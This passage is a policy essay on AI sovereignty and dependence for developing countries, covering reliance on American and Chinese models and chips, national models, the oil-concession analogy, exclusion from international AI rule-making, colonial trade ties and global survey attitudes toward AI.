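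Adopting Chinese models may give a government a second foreign supplier rather than an escape from dependence. Nkrumah's remark about exchanging one master for another is a fair warning, and the Middle East Institute describes how China is spreading its chips, clouds and models to the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. A Chinese model can also carry Chinese censorship, as DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Ai Weiwei illustrates. But no one can take back a model that a government has already downloaded. If Z.ai stopped publishing models, the government would lose future improvements but keep its existing service.

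Chips are different because they wear out and buyers have few alternatives. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A country that switches to a Chinese model will therefore probably still run it on chips designed in America and subject to American export rules.

A second supplier still helps if a government can use competition between the two to get better terms. Few governments had that chance in data centres when Richardson and colleagues collected their data. The researchers identified investment by American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, by Chinese but not American operators in eight, and by both in only five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Governments in two of these, Kenya and Chile, proposed or passed rules that suited foreign technology companies, so having both suppliers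 does not guarantee a tougher government.

Many governments and universities are building their own models. By some accounts, Singapore's SEA-LION has handled Indonesian languages better than leading companies' models. South Korea's effort gained support after GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea governs, as disputed with Japan. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, a Latin American project. The South African company Lelapa AI has released InkubaLM, a small model for five African languages.

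Few of these models are fully independent. Latam-GPT builds on Meta's Llama, and a 2025 version of SEA-LION builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Building on an existing model avoids the enormous cost of training one from scratch and gives the makers control over later training, but not over what the model first learned. The experiment in which an Indian model Westernised its users' writing shows why this lack of control matters.

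The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt cheap "small AI" to local languages and tasks and leave the largest models to others. This is close to Hao's advice, though the Bank bases it on costs. Brookings (2026) calls its version "managed interdependence", in which a country lists what it depends on at each level, from minerals to applications, finds second suppliers where it can, and insists on standards that make switching easier.

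Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that states other than the United States and China should pool enough computing power to make their dependence reversible. The pool would only have to keep essential services running while a government found another supplier, so it would not have to match Google's computing power.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that a country that fails to adopt AI at scale may lose competitiveness and eventually part of its sovereignty, which is a reason to worry less about who supplies the AI. A poor country that waits for a local model could certainly lose a lot through the delay. The argument is less persuasive for services that would be hard to move later, where a slightly worse system that the country can run itself may be the better choice.

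### The comparison with oil

The oil concessions of the twentieth century may be a closer historical parallel than the colonies. In the Middle East, governments granted American and British companies exclusive rights over large areas of land, so a foreign firm controlled part of a state's territory while the state remained formally independent. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) see a similar risk in the sale of "sovereign" AI, because the seller gets to define what sovereignty means.

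The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outsiders from decisions, and recognition by other states. A "sovereign cloud" that keeps data inside the country gives the state some control over what crosses its border, but it may do nothing to exclude outsiders from its decisions, which is the kind of sovereignty Nkrumah cared about.

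Yew and colleagues admit the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something the host country had, while AI companies come to sell. This probably puts AI's customers in a weaker position. Oil-producing states eventually took over their industries because the oil was in their ground and the companies could not move it. A government that seized a data centre would own chips that become outdated within a few years, and the supplier could stop updating the software.

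Even so, countries that owned their oil could not always sell it. After Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, a British-led boycott stopped most of its exports, and two years later Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister who had nationalised it. Producers did much better in the 1970s, when they had more buyers and acted together. This history supports pooling computing power and bargaining jointly more than each country building alone.

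Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology actually passes to the buyer and tracing where its data goes. Both would help in judging a contract. If local engineers could not run the system after the supplier left, the "sovereign" label would be hard to justify.

### Who writes the international rules

Outsiders other than suppliers also have influence. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries have to adapt to rules they had little part in writing. They point to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to the "Brussels Effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European Union standards because the European market is too large to ignore.

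*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, had joined every initiative, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. This is strong evidence of exclusion, although joining a declaration does not always give a country much influence over it.

Poorer countries also write their own rules. The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted an AI strategy in July 2024 that lists "risks to African values" alongside environmental harm, bias and unemployment. A year later, about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. Okolo and Raji criticise a Nigerian bill because, unlike European law, it does not sort AI systems by level of risk. The omission may be a weakness, but it also suggests that Nigerian legislators are not simply copying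 European law.

The African strategy is not binding, and most African governments have little leverage over large AI companies. The European Union can fine a company or close a valuable market to it. A government with few paying customers cannot do much of either alone, so small countries have a reason to negotiate as a group. Singapore and Rwanda took a step toward this with an AI guide for the 108-member Forum of Small States.

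### Do colonial ties predict trade?

The most direct statistical test of the colonial explanation would use a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining trade between countries. In simple form it is:

log(trade) = a + b₁ log(size of both economies) − b₂ log(distance) + b₃(shared language) + b₄(colonial tie)

The last term is 1 if one country once ruled the other and 0 if not. If b₄ is clearly above zero, the two countries trade more than we would expect from their size, distance and language. To study data work, a researcher would replace trade with the value of labelling contracts and add the difference in wages.

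The nearest well-established result concerns trade in ordinary goods. In *The Erosion of Colonial Trade Linkages after Independence* (2010), the economists Keith Head, Thierry Mayer and John Ries found that trade between a colony and its former ruler hardly changed immediately after independence, but had shrunk by about 65% on average after four decades. Colonial ties might fade more slowly in data work, which depends heavily on language and not at all on shipping costs.

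Data centre ownership is a rougher test of whether old colonial links decide who supplies AI infrastructure. If they did, British, French, Spanish and Portuguese companies should be prominent, but foreign operators from outside the United States and China run projects worth only 1% of the investment that Richardson and colleagues recorded. Madagascar, a former French colony, does have French-owned outsourcing firms, so colonial ties may matter much more for labour than for computing. The figures don't rule out neocolonialism in Nkrumah's sense, in which the controlling power need not be the former colonial ruler.

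### Hope, worry and the privilege of pessimism

People in many poorer countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands agreed. However, Ipsos surveys people online, and its samples in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, educated or wealthy than the general population.

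The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 25 countries and found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Brazil is in the Global South and South Korea is rich, so the North-South divide explains only part of the difference. Around half of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians, and opinions may change as people learn more.

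Academic writing gives a gloomier impression. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) reports that fears in Africa centre on dependence, inequality and "data colonialism". But it reviews articles and policy reports in English, so it is better evidence of what scholars worry about than of what most Africans think.

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, argues in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024) that pessimism about technology is a privilege. People who already have good schools, banks and safe places to meet can more easily reject a flawed app. A young woman in a poor Indian town who has none of these may find the same app a way to study, earn money or talk freely. Arora thinks that critics who describe such users as victims overlook the users' judgement about their own lives, and that this is uncomfortably close to the paternalism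 of colonial officials.

This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to speak for the Global South without asking people there. It is weaker against critics from the places concerned, such as the Māori broadcasters and the Kenyan moderators. Many of these critics also want the technology or the jobs, but on better terms.

Public approval of generative AI does not show that companies offer it on fair terms. Someone who likes a free chatbot may not know what the company does with her conversations or what it charges her government.

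The surveys could address the disagreement more directly by asking about terms as well as attitudes. They could state the price and data rules of a foreign service and a slightly worse local one, then ask respondents to choose between them. If most Kenyans or Indonesians still chose the foreign service, critics would find it harder to argue that people accept it only because they do not know the terms.
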